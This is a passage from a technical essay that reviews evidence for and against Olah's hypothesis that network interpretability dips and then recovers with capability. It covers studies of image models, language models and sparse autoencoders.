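This is a real valley, with clean structure on both sides, although a person would see the structure on the left only if they thought to look for individual training examples. This account predicts that more data can take a network out of the valley without any increase in its size, and that a little more data can sometimes make a network harder to read. The capacity argument gives no reason to expect the second effect.

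Olah also suggested that limited capacity might produce odd heuristics, which then make heavier use of superposition. In that case, untangling the features of a moderately capable network should reveal many narrow heuristics, each fairly clean by itself. A stronger network should have fewer of them for the same task. This result would make it hard to choose between the explanations, because researchers would find clean features in a network that still relied on bad heuristics.

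Olah's last suggestion was that the valley might be specific to vision models, or to the few he had studied. If so, networks that work with text or symbols should show no valley, whatever their capacity. Confusion and superposition do not divide neatly between image and language models. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) tested whether combinations of units in image models are easier to interpret than single units, and found results consistent with superposition in both image models and the brain's visual cortex. These results do not show whether weak models outside vision are confused, a question on which Olah's critics had some evidence.

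### Nanda's objection

*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* grew out of an exchange between its author and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Nanda was not convinced that the valley existed, at least in language. His reason was that transformers with one layer are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and usually a block of ordinary units.)

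The post's author replied that this agreed with Olah's graph. Tiny transformers would be with the simple models at the high point on the far left, and large ones would still be in the valley. Nanda answered that the graph probably differed between image networks and language transformers.

A later reply to Olah in the same discussion, apparently also from Nanda, included another example, a tiny network trained on modular addition that had turned out to be very clean. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. The network Nanda analyzed used a clock with 113 positions. It received two numbers, a and b, and had to give the position of their sum.

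There are 12,769 such pairs, and a network could in principle memorise them all. Nanda found that his network had learned a general method based on rotation. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, and the sum wraps around automatically because a turn of 370° ends in the same place as a turn of 10°.

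In more detail, the network picks a frequency k and represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b. Then it multiplies and combines these values according to a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching rule gives the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct sum.

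A single frequency does not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) lists the five frequencies that the network relies on (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals about 1.4.

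*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a small set of shared waves can represent the whole addition table without separate entries. In the capacity argument, a true concept is shorter than the alternatives in this sense.

Nanda's network also supports the overfitting explanation. It memorised its training sums first, and only much later began to get new sums right. It had the same units throughout, so it did not become readable by gaining capacity.

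Working out how networks do this one-line sum has still taken more rounds of research than "very clean" might suggest. Researchers later found networks that seemed to add by a different method, which they nicknamed the pizza to distinguish it from Nanda's clock. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* then argued that the clock and the pizza are two forms of one mechanism.

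### Are these networks to the left of the valley?

The modular addition network is small, but it adds on a 113-hour clock almost without error, which is better than most people could do in their heads. If the horizontal axis measures skill at the task, the network belongs at human level or beyond. It also isn't simple in the way linear regression is, because a reader who hasn't thought of looking for angles can't make sense of its weights. So the reply that Nanda received doesn't work for this network. The network is still consistent with the capacity argument. That argument says networks learn confused concepts when the true concept is too big for them, and this concept was small enough to fit.

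The apparent author of the modular addition comment had a different explanation, which was that discrete inputs lend themselves to clean, logical algorithms. Image networks would be messier because they have to spend many of their parameters on turning pixels into anything meaningful in the first place. (The comment ended by admitting that this might be overfitting too.)

There is now some evidence against this guess. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes networks that receive images representing a and b and must generate the image representing their sum. These networks, too, contained the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric rule requires. Working with pixels evidently doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning a clean algorithm, and whether the task has such an algorithm may matter more.

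One-layer language models are a better test of the reply, because language has no such compact rule and these models really are weak at their task. They were called easy to interpret partly because a one-layer transformer with only attention heads behaves much like a set of lookup tables. One entry might make "France" more likely when "Paris" came earlier and the current word is "in". If lookup tables fully described these models, they would be about as easy to interpret as linear regression.

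*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in 2026, suggests that it isn't once the ordinary units are included. The researchers took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part of the computation. This produced about 331 million weights. Removing the 85% with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.1 nats (the usual unit of prediction error), but left about 50 million weights.

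Many of the weights are also misleading. For example, to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Three paths through the network contribute to the prediction. One gives its highest score to "Mrs", another to "ely" and the third to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three. The model also has a large weight in favour of following "IN" with "utions", although that sequence never occurs in the training text.

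The researchers attribute the "utions" weight to superposition, although the weights look just like the mixture of bad heuristics that Olah described. The model has 4,096 tokens and passes all its information through 256 dimensions, so the connections it needs also create unneeded ones. A person reading the weights could easily mistake these unneeded connections for a confused concept.

So a one-layer language model is easier to interpret than a large one, but it is already well below the high point on the left of the curve. One commenter on the forum post placed that high point at an even simpler model, which looks only at which words are present and ignores their order. Every language model under discussion would then be on the downward slope. This view is consistent, and it allows the left side of the valley to still apply to language models.

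It doesn't support the right side of the valley, where some larger language model would have to be easier to read than a smaller one. Nobody in the discussion offered an example of this, and the post's author seems to have accepted that models like GPT might never reach that side.

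## Tests in image models

Olah first noticed interpretability rising with capability in image networks, and researchers have since compared hundreds of these networks. Whether interpretability rises or falls with capability in these comparisons depends largely on how the researchers measured interpretability.

### Counting units that match a named concept

Early support for the rise came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They collected pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they found the places in the pictures where its activity was in the top 0.5%, and compared those places with the area marked for each concept:

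overlap = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these holds)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its best overlap exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of their area to pass it. The researchers found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A network's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector in its last convolutional layer, so ten dog detectors count once.

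In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

ResNet-152 had the most detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) ranked above AlexNet, which agrees with Olah's impression that GoogLeNet is easier to read. The ranking is also close to the networks' order of accuracy, which fits the hypothesis that interpretability at first rises with capability.

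But a network with more units has more chances to add to its count. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added DenseNet-161, which came second. They also divided each network's count by its number of units, and VGG-16 then came first.

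Widening a layer can increase the number of detectors even when capability stays the same. Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and removed the fully connected layers after it. The new network had many more detectors, although its accuracy on photographs of scenes was half a percentage point lower.

They also replaced the units of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of the same units. The mixing destroys no information, and later layers can undo it, so the network can classify pictures exactly as well as before. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector unit fell by 80%. Two equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how many readable units they have.

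### Asking people about single units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people's understanding directly, without a list of concepts. In their two-choice task, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Colin and colleagues later corrected this study's scores for guessing.

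The researchers chose nine networks that differed in size, design and training data. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

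Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and neither a larger model nor more data helped. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers (transformers that process an image as a row of patches), than on GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old.

The researchers also found that networks whose classifications more closely resembled people's scored no better. This counts against Olah's explanation that networks become readable as their concepts come to resemble ours, but it isn't decisive, because a network could make human-like choices for reasons that no person would recognise.

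The 80% figure also overstates how much people understood. The test used the ImageNet images that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers repeated the task for two of the networks with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of each unit's activity, performance dropped sharply. Participants could recognise a unit's most extreme images but had a poor idea of what it did the rest of the time.

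### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing nine networks cost at least $12,000. To test more, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a study from 2024, had a program do the two-choice task. The program relies on DreamSim, a tool trained to match people's judgments of how alike two pictures look. It first calculates a margin for each of the two new images:

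margin = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

It then converts the difference between the margins into a probability of choosing correctly:

P(correct) = σ(α × (margin of the right image − margin of the wrong image))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 when the margins are equal and approaches 1 as the right image's margin increases relative to the wrong image's, and α controls how quickly it rises. Suppose the right image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong image has 0.35 and 0.4. The margins are 0.3 and −0.05, a difference of 0.35 in favour of the right image. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs of images.

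The score correlates strongly with human performance, at 0.98 across the nine networks from 2023 and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data limits the single-unit correlation to at most 0.82. They also used the score to pick units that nobody had tested, taking the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants found the first group easiest and the second hardest.

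The score is high when a unit's most activating images look alike. A unit with a crisp rule that covers very different-looking images would score low, as would a unit that responds to several unrelated things. A low score therefore can't distinguish an alien concept from a confused one.

### What 835 networks show

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks for interpretability. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54 in the paper's figure and −0.5 in its text. At −0.54, accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in scores.

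The researchers also listed the networks for which no alternative was better on both accuracy and readability. These are some of them:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 (small) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

A list chosen this way has to slope downwards, so the steepness of the slope is more informative than its direction. Between GoogLeNet and the ResNet-50 variant, accuracy rises by 12 percentage points while the score falls by less than one. The best scores drop faster at higher accuracies, but there are evidently large exceptions to the general tendency for accurate networks to be less readable.

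This study can't test the valley. AlexNet isn't among the 835 networks, and the accuracy axis starts at 60%, slightly above AlexNet's level. The weaker networks are mostly compact modern designs, such as the MobileNets built for phones, rather than early attempts at image recognition. Olah thought the hardest networks to read were weaker still, with a single hidden layer. If he was right, nearly all of the networks in this study should already be past the valley.

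The study does cover the range where a decline should appear, and scores do fall there. But most of the difference between networks comes from their worst units. The best units score about 0.95 almost everywhere, while the networks with the most uneven scores have a separate group of units only slightly above 0.5, the level of guessing. (The type of layer also matters. Normalisation layers, which rescale activity, tend to score lower than others, so a network's average depends partly on its mix of layers.)

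Superposition could produce such a group of unreadable units, and a small experiment in the paper's appendix provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, using ten times as many features as the layer had units. The features averaged up to 0.922, higher than the units of any whole network in the comparison. Doing the same with a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912 made little difference. At least in that ResNet layer, much of the difficulty seems to have come from readable features sharing units. However, the researchers did not run the autoencoders on a randomised copy of the network, and Heap and colleagues' results in language models are a reason to want that control.

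### The rise and fall within one training run

A training run offers another way to look at the left of the curve, because a partly trained network is a weak one. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through ImageNet) and scored it after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 during the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. Nearly all of the initial jump came from the later layers.

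At its peak, the partly trained network scored higher than any of the fully trained ones. The researchers hypothesize that a network early in training improves fastest by learning very simple detectors, which people understand easily, and that later training replaces these with more complex ones. A detector for blue, for example, would help because blue slightly raises the chance that a picture shows a fish. In units whose scores dropped sharply, the most activating images did change from obvious visual themes to less clear-cut ones.

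*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) supports part of Zimmermann and colleagues' explanation. It followed more than 10,000 features of an ImageNet network through training and found that complex features tend to appear later than simple ones. The paper defines a feature's complexity as the amount of computation the network needs to extract it, which may not match how hard people find the feature to understand. It also found that the network's most important features became simpler during training, which the explanation does not predict.

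Features can also become more specialised without becoming harder to read. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a network trained on images and text together, with features designed to be readable. During training, one feature changed from representing football players in general to representing Lionel Messi, and another changed from eye makeup to conjunctivitis, but both were still easy to understand.

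Probes show the opposite trend from the unit scores. *FastCAV* (2025) trained probes for human concepts at successive stages of a ResNet-50's training on ImageNet, and the probes became more accurate as training progressed. Both results can be true if the network learns human concepts but spreads each one across many units. Researchers using probes could then conclude that the network was becoming more human-like even as its single units became harder to read.

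### Whether GoogLeNet marks the peak

GoogLeNet's first place might mark the peak of Olah's curve, which he expected near human level. The organisers of the ImageNet competition compared the network with a person who had practised the task. GoogLeNet's five guesses missed the right label about 7% of the time, and the person's about 5%. The 835 networks also include several of GoogLeNet's more accurate successors, such as Inception v3 and v4, and all of these scored lower than GoogLeNet.

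But GoogLeNet's first place does not by itself show a peak, since some network had to rank first. The other networks near the top of the table are ResNets with quite different accuracies. The comparison includes no weaker versions of GoogLeNet, so it cannot show whether interpretability first rose with capability within that family.

Human-level accuracy on ImageNet is also an odd benchmark, because the dataset's 1,000 categories include well over a hundred dog breeds, and a person's error rate depends heavily on how many of them they have learned to tell apart. A network can pass that level by memorising breeds, so passing it is little evidence that the network's concepts for wheels or faces have become alien.

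The ResNet-50 training run is the strongest reason to doubt that GoogLeNet marks the peak of interpretability. If units are most readable when a network's concepts are most like ours, the ResNet-50's units should have been most readable when its accuracy was near a person's. But they were most readable after one epoch, when the network was still a poor classifier.

ResNet-50's score fell during training and never recovered, even though the finished network is more accurate than GoogLeNet. A defender of the curve could place a network after one epoch at the far left, with linear regression, because it has learned only simple things. But then its score should fall into the valley and recover as its concepts become crisp. The defender could also limit the curve to finished networks, which would be consistent but would give up the idea that weak networks are hard to read because they are weak.

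### Why the results conflict

Network Dissection and the 2024 study both tested GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. Of these four, GoogLeNet ranks last in Network Dissection and first in the 2024 study. Because both studies tested these same networks, the difference must come from how they measure interpretability.

Zhou and colleagues preferred to count the concepts a network has detectors for, because the count reflects how many different things the network can detect. ResNet-152 could have detectors for more concepts than GoogLeNet but also more unreadable units, which would give it a higher count but a lower average interpretability per unit. The average is the fairer test of whether interpretability rises as models grow more capable.

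The measures also differ in what they count. Network Dissection's list has only 11 colours, so a layer full of colour detectors can score at most 11 points for them, whereas each of those units could do well on the automated score. This may explain why the timing differs during training. Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through its 2.4 million scene photographs. By about that point in its own training, the ResNet-50's score had already peaked. The networks and data differ, but the order makes sense if simple visual themes come first and nameable objects later.

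Finally, Network Dissection ranked networks by their last convolutional layer, while the automated score covers nearly the whole network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) helps to separate this difference from the others. It measures a unit's "clarity" by how similar its most activating images are to one another, which resembles the automated score, but it covers only the layer before the output. Its results look more like those of Network Dissection. Among convolutional networks, smaller and weaker ones generally had less interpretable units, and a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer units than the standard version.

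The improvement showed in how the two ResNets recognised the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. The standard one used a unit for anything like a mop, which it also used to recognise mops, while the better-trained one had a unit specific to the dog. But vision transformers had less clear units than ResNets, so design mattered as well as accuracy, and *SemanticLens* provides only limited support for the hypothesised rise in interpretability.

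Neither measure shows both halves of an inverted U. On Network Dissection's count, readability rises from AlexNet to GoogLeNet and keeps rising up to ResNet-152. On the automated score, it falls after GoogLeNet, but nobody has reported a figure for AlexNet. It would be a mistake to combine the rise on one measure with the fall on the other.

### Newer models and better units

Single units may be the wrong thing to score. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated units and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found the features clearer in every layer. If superposition is worse in some networks than in others, comparing their units partly measures how much each network mixes its features.

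Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to compare six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images, in some cases with captions. After studying examples of a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new picture or described it in words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

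On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of the two label-trained models scored 86, while the four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less when describing the foundation models' features. The foundation models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, so the result resembles a decline in interpretability as capability grows.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that interpretability is unrelated to capability, because none of the correlations with performance were significant. Six models are too few to support that. With so few, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.8 to reach significance, and the ones with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. A moderate decline would have gone undetected. (The smaller label-trained model scored 80 on the clicking task, below the larger one's 86. That is what the rise would predict,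 but with only two models it is little more than an anecdote.)

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may succeed partly through "superhuman" features, which work well but are hard for people to understand. This is close to what Olah expected on the downward slope. It also fits their finding that models had more readable features when their broad measures of similarity matched people's judgments. But the best predictor of readability was how much of the picture a feature responded to. Features that responded to a small area were easier to read than those that responded to large, diffuse regions. A feature spread over half a picture is hard to point to even if its concept is familiar. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was among the more readable foundation models despite being one of the most capable.

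Another apparent decline turned out to depend on the method. *LatentLens* (2026) measured what share of the internal representations of image patches it could interpret in language models that accept images. The share was 55 to 62% in two models with 7 billion parameters, but only 33 to 35% in two with more than 30 billion. An update in November 2026 rescaled each dimension of the models' activity before the comparison. This removed the dips in the three models where they were largest, and interpretability then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers.

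Some hard features look like crisp concepts that people rarely use. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that vision transformers have middle-layer features for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. These features took considerable effort to interpret, but each has a short description that a person can use to look for the same thing in a photograph. Colin and colleagues' participants had only example images, so some of the features they couldn't interpret may be of this kind.

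## Tests in language models

Developers often release language models in families of several sizes that share a design and training text. This makes language models a better test of Olah's curve than image models in one respect, because researchers can vary a model's size while changing little else. Most of the families researchers have measured contain fairly weak models, so the results mainly concern the part of the curve where interpretability rises.

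### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

The first large study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), found evidence against a rise in interpretability. It used GPT-4 to write and then test descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method. The researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received text of this kind, with the neuron's activity marked on each token, and wrote a short explanation such as "words to do with snow". GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using only the explanation and a piece of text to guess how active the neuron would be at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real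 activity, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Scores fell as the explained model got larger. OpenAI's summary of the study says the technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain", and Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet".

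At face value, this decline is the opposite of what Olah's curve predicts for models below human level. But scores also fell from the early layers of GPT-2 to the later ones, and the two declines may have the same cause. Neurons in early layers often respond to particular words, which are easy to describe. Later neurons depend more on context, and a larger model may do more of this context-dependent processing. If so, one short sentence will describe its neurons less well, even if their concepts are familiar.

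Like the automated score for image models, this score does not show why a result is low. OpenAI noted that a neuron might score low because its behavior is too complex to describe briefly, because it responds to many unrelated things, or because it represents a single concept that people have no word for.

Bills and colleagues also found that some of the difficulty came from looking at single neurons. They picked a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. Directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. This shows that a layer with unreadable neurons can contain readable features, as superposition predicts. It doesn't show that the whole layer is readable, because the procedure selects directions that are easy to explain.

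Explanations also improved when a stronger model wrote them. GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did, so the low scores in 2023 partly reflect its limitations as an explainer.

### Dictionaries for larger models

Sparse autoencoders were meant to address the problem with single neurons. But Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models need larger dictionaries, and that enlarging the dictionary reduced reconstruction error more slowly in the larger models of the GPT-4 family.

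The researchers fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. For a dictionary that can use only 32 features at a time, the formula splits the error into two parts. One part shrinks as the dictionary grows, but halving it takes about 70 times as many features. Larger dictionaries also need more training text, so the computing goes up roughly a thousandfold. The other part, about 20% of the variation in the layer's activity, remains however large the dictionary is. The researchers hadn't expected this remainder, and suggested that it might be noise, or structure that a list of features cannot represent.

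These figures measure effort, not how muddled the concepts are. Gao and colleagues also fixed the number of active features at 32 when they compared models of different sizes. If a larger model represents more things at once, this limit will make its activity look harder to reconstruct even when every feature is familiar.

The tool also caused some of the difficulty. In large dictionaries, many features stop activating during training and become useless. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of features without precautions, but with precautions to only 7% of the 16 million features in their GPT-4 dictionary. Researchers have since released dictionaries for several families of open models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes these releases as evidence that interpretable features appear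 consistently across different designs, though training dictionaries for large models remains expensive.

Larger models may also have narrower features. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, a model's representations become sparser and more specific on average as it grows, with general concepts splitting into more detailed ones. A narrow feature, such as one for blue cheese, can be as easy to understand as a general one for food, but there are many more narrow features to interpret.

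Explanations of narrow features can also score too well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score because the test relies heavily on text where the feature is active, which always contains "stop". Suppose 1,000 words of ordinary text contain 20 uses of "stop", and only five of them follow "don't" or "can't". On this text, the explanation's correlation with the feature would be only about 0.5. Gao and colleagues warned that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Scores could then rise because the test had become more lenient.

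### How stable the scores are

More recent work gives further reasons to be careful with such scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored dictionary features in two language models, with 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They varied the text collection, the random sample of examples from it, the AI that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They also varied the design of the dictionary, which is what researchers usually want to compare.

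In the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in the kind of score that Bills and colleagues used, while the design of the dictionary accounted for less than 7%. When the researchers drew new examples from the same texts, the ten best features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance.

Averages over many features were steadier, and testing the curve requires only averages. But the smaller model's average score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which of four collections of text the researchers used. (Some of this variation could be real, since features for English prose rarely activate on computer code.) A gap of 0.1 between two models therefore means little if two teams measured them in different ways.

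*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, reports that studies disagree on whether more capable models tend to have more neurons that each represent one thing. One study found that models perform better when their neurons are less specialised, while another found that specialisation increases with a model's capacity.

### Neurons that recur in different models

The disagreement may arise because different neurons in the same network change in opposite directions with scale. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match, and named these "Rosetta Neurons".

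The language models had between roughly 100 million and 30 billion parameters and came from four families. In larger models the number of shared neurons went up, but more slowly than the total:

shared neurons = c × (all neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

A network with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks produced few matches and showed no consistent trend with size. Heap and colleagues' results on randomised models show why this kind of control is needed.

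The researchers then measured how selective the neurons were. Each neuron makes some words more likely in the model's output and others less likely. A selective neuron strongly affects a few words and barely affects the rest. In Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same amount of the same text, shared neurons were more selective in larger models. The other neurons were unselective at every size.

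Larger Pythia models also had more specialised shared neurons, with a growing emphasis on code and mathematics. One neuron in the version with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. When the researchers used this neuron alone to pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. An unshared neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09. The researchers chose the JavaScript neuron as a case study, so its score is weak evidence about the typical shared neuron.

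Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a simple model of superposition. A network has N neurons and more features than it can keep apart. Each feature has an importance w, and s measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network does best by maximising

sum over features of w × log(1 + s)

while the total of all the s values stays below a budget proportional to N. The logarithm means that cleaning up a muddled feature is worth more than polishing a clean one. The best solution isolates the most important features and leaves the others mixed together.

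If a feature's importance falls with the square of its rank, the tenth feature matters a hundredth as much as the first. A network with four times as many neurons will then isolate about twice as many features, and the features that were already clean will become about four times cleaner. The larger network will also represent new minor features, but it will store them mixed together, so clean neurons will make up a smaller share of the network even though there are more of them.

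In this model, the average cleanness per neuron doesn't change with size, because the budget is proportional to the number of neurons. A study that averages over every neuron could therefore find no trend despite large changes among the neurons. Something like this may have happened with image models, where people did about equally well on networks of very different sizes. Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge neurons from a family of image models. As the models grew, it found a single coherent theme more often in shared neurons and less often in the others.

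These results show a partial rise in interpretability. Larger models have more crisp structure, but a smaller share of their neurons have it, much like the difference between the amount and share of skills. The share may understate what people could read, since an unselective neuron can still contribute to clean features spread over many neurons. The amount may overstate it, since two models that learn from the same text could both arrive at a concept that no person has, and the neurons for that concept would count as shared.

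### "Cheese" and "fromage"

In March 2025, Anthropic published more direct evidence for a rise. Its researchers compared the features that become active when a model reads the same passage in different languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models at the time, as in a smaller model. Most of the sharing was in the middle layers, while the first and last layers are more specific to the language of the input or output.

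Sharing features across languages should make a model easier to describe. Suppose a small model has one feature for "cheese" in English text and another for "fromage" in French text. A person explaining the model has to find and describe both. They also have to work out how each feature connects to milk, mould and wine, and the two sets of connections may differ. If a larger model has a single feature for cheese, the person needs to describe the concept and its connections only once. The model still has to convert words into the concept and back, but that part is simple.

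The capacity argument applies here too, because sharing concepts across languages saves more connections as the number of languages grows. If a model knows 1,000 concepts in ten languages, and each concept has 20 connections to others, storing the concepts separately for each language takes 200,000 connections, while sharing them takes 20,000.

The finding fits the rising part of Olah's curve, but a more abstract feature isn't necessarily easier to interpret. A feature that responds to "cheese", "fromage" and a photograph of cheddar is easy to name because people already have the concept. Another feature might respond to passages in six languages about soy sauce, a disputed will and a delayed train. It would be just as abstract, but a reader might never work out what the passages had in common. A model that shares features across languages treats translations alike, but it may not group things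 as people do.

Sharing between languages should keep increasing even if interpretability declines past human level. For example, a concept of cause and effect that is alien to humans would be as useful in French as in English, so a strong model would likely use it in both. Measuring sharing can therefore provide evidence that interpretability rises at first, but it would probably not reveal the peak.

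Anthropic's comparison also involved only two models, and no one tested whether people found the larger model's shared features easier to understand. The result is compatible with the review's claim that features get narrower as models grow. A larger model could merge its English and French features for cheese and also acquire separate ones for rennet and Roquefort. It would then have fewer duplicates but more distinct concepts, and interpreting all its features could take more or less work in total.

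### Harder to understand or better suited to the tools

Researchers who work with language models disagree about whether larger ones are easier or harder to interpret. *The Plan − 2024 Update*, a forum post about one alignment research programme, argued that interpretability researchers should focus on image networks instead of language models. One commenter replied that the "word on the street" was that more techniques work on bigger and smarter language models, presumably because their representations have more structure. Another said this wasn't at all obvious and would "weakly bet that larger models are harder to interpret", even setting aside that they have more capabilities to study.

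A third commenter compared models to cliffs and suggested that climbing tools might work better on a big cliff even though it is harder to climb. So both earlier commenters could be right. A probe might find a cleaner signal for "this sentence is false" in a large model than in a small one, while a complete account of the large model is further out of reach. The commenter concluded that interpretability tools meant for large models should be tested on large models, even if they never explain those models completely.

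The word "larger" was also confusing. One commenter expected the larger of two equally capable models to have less superposition and be easier to read. That holds only if the extra neurons aren't taken up by new features. Another participant asked for a concrete example of a technique that works better on larger models, but nobody in the exchange gave one.

One commenter thought interpretability works best within a middle range of capability, which is also an inverted U. The commenter considered models weaker than GPT-2 too primitive for human intuitions about thinking to apply, and thought that what people learn from them may not carry over to larger models. That would put one-layer transformers outside the useful range, even though they are easy to read. In the commenter's view, very capable models are harder to interpret because experiments cost more, dictionaries have to grow, and wide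 models have room for vastly more features, which may be finer and more complex.

The comment doesn't mention alien concepts, so the decline it describes could begin well before human level and would have a different cause from Olah's. Its point about room is also weaker than it looks, because a network may not use all the directions available to it. The number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with a network's width, but when Elhage and colleagues doubled the width of their toy network, it learned only twice as many features.

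### Models built to be readable

Developers trained the models discussed so far only to predict text. They can also train a model to be readable, and Guide Labs has published the most detailed evidence on how readability changes with model size. Its flagship model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, then used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, passage by passage.

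An ordinary language model processes text through many layers and ends up with a list of numbers, h, from which it computes a score for every possible next word. Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module just before this last step. The module splits h into parts:

h = known + unknown + leftover

The known part is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept in the library, and the weights reflect how strongly the model detects each concept. The unknown part has the same form but uses a much larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model learns itself. The leftover is whatever those two parts don't capture. Because the last step is linear, a word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, so a person can see, for example, how much "publishing" raised the score of "editor". During training, the researchers sometimes removed the leftover at random to reduce the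 model's reliance on it.

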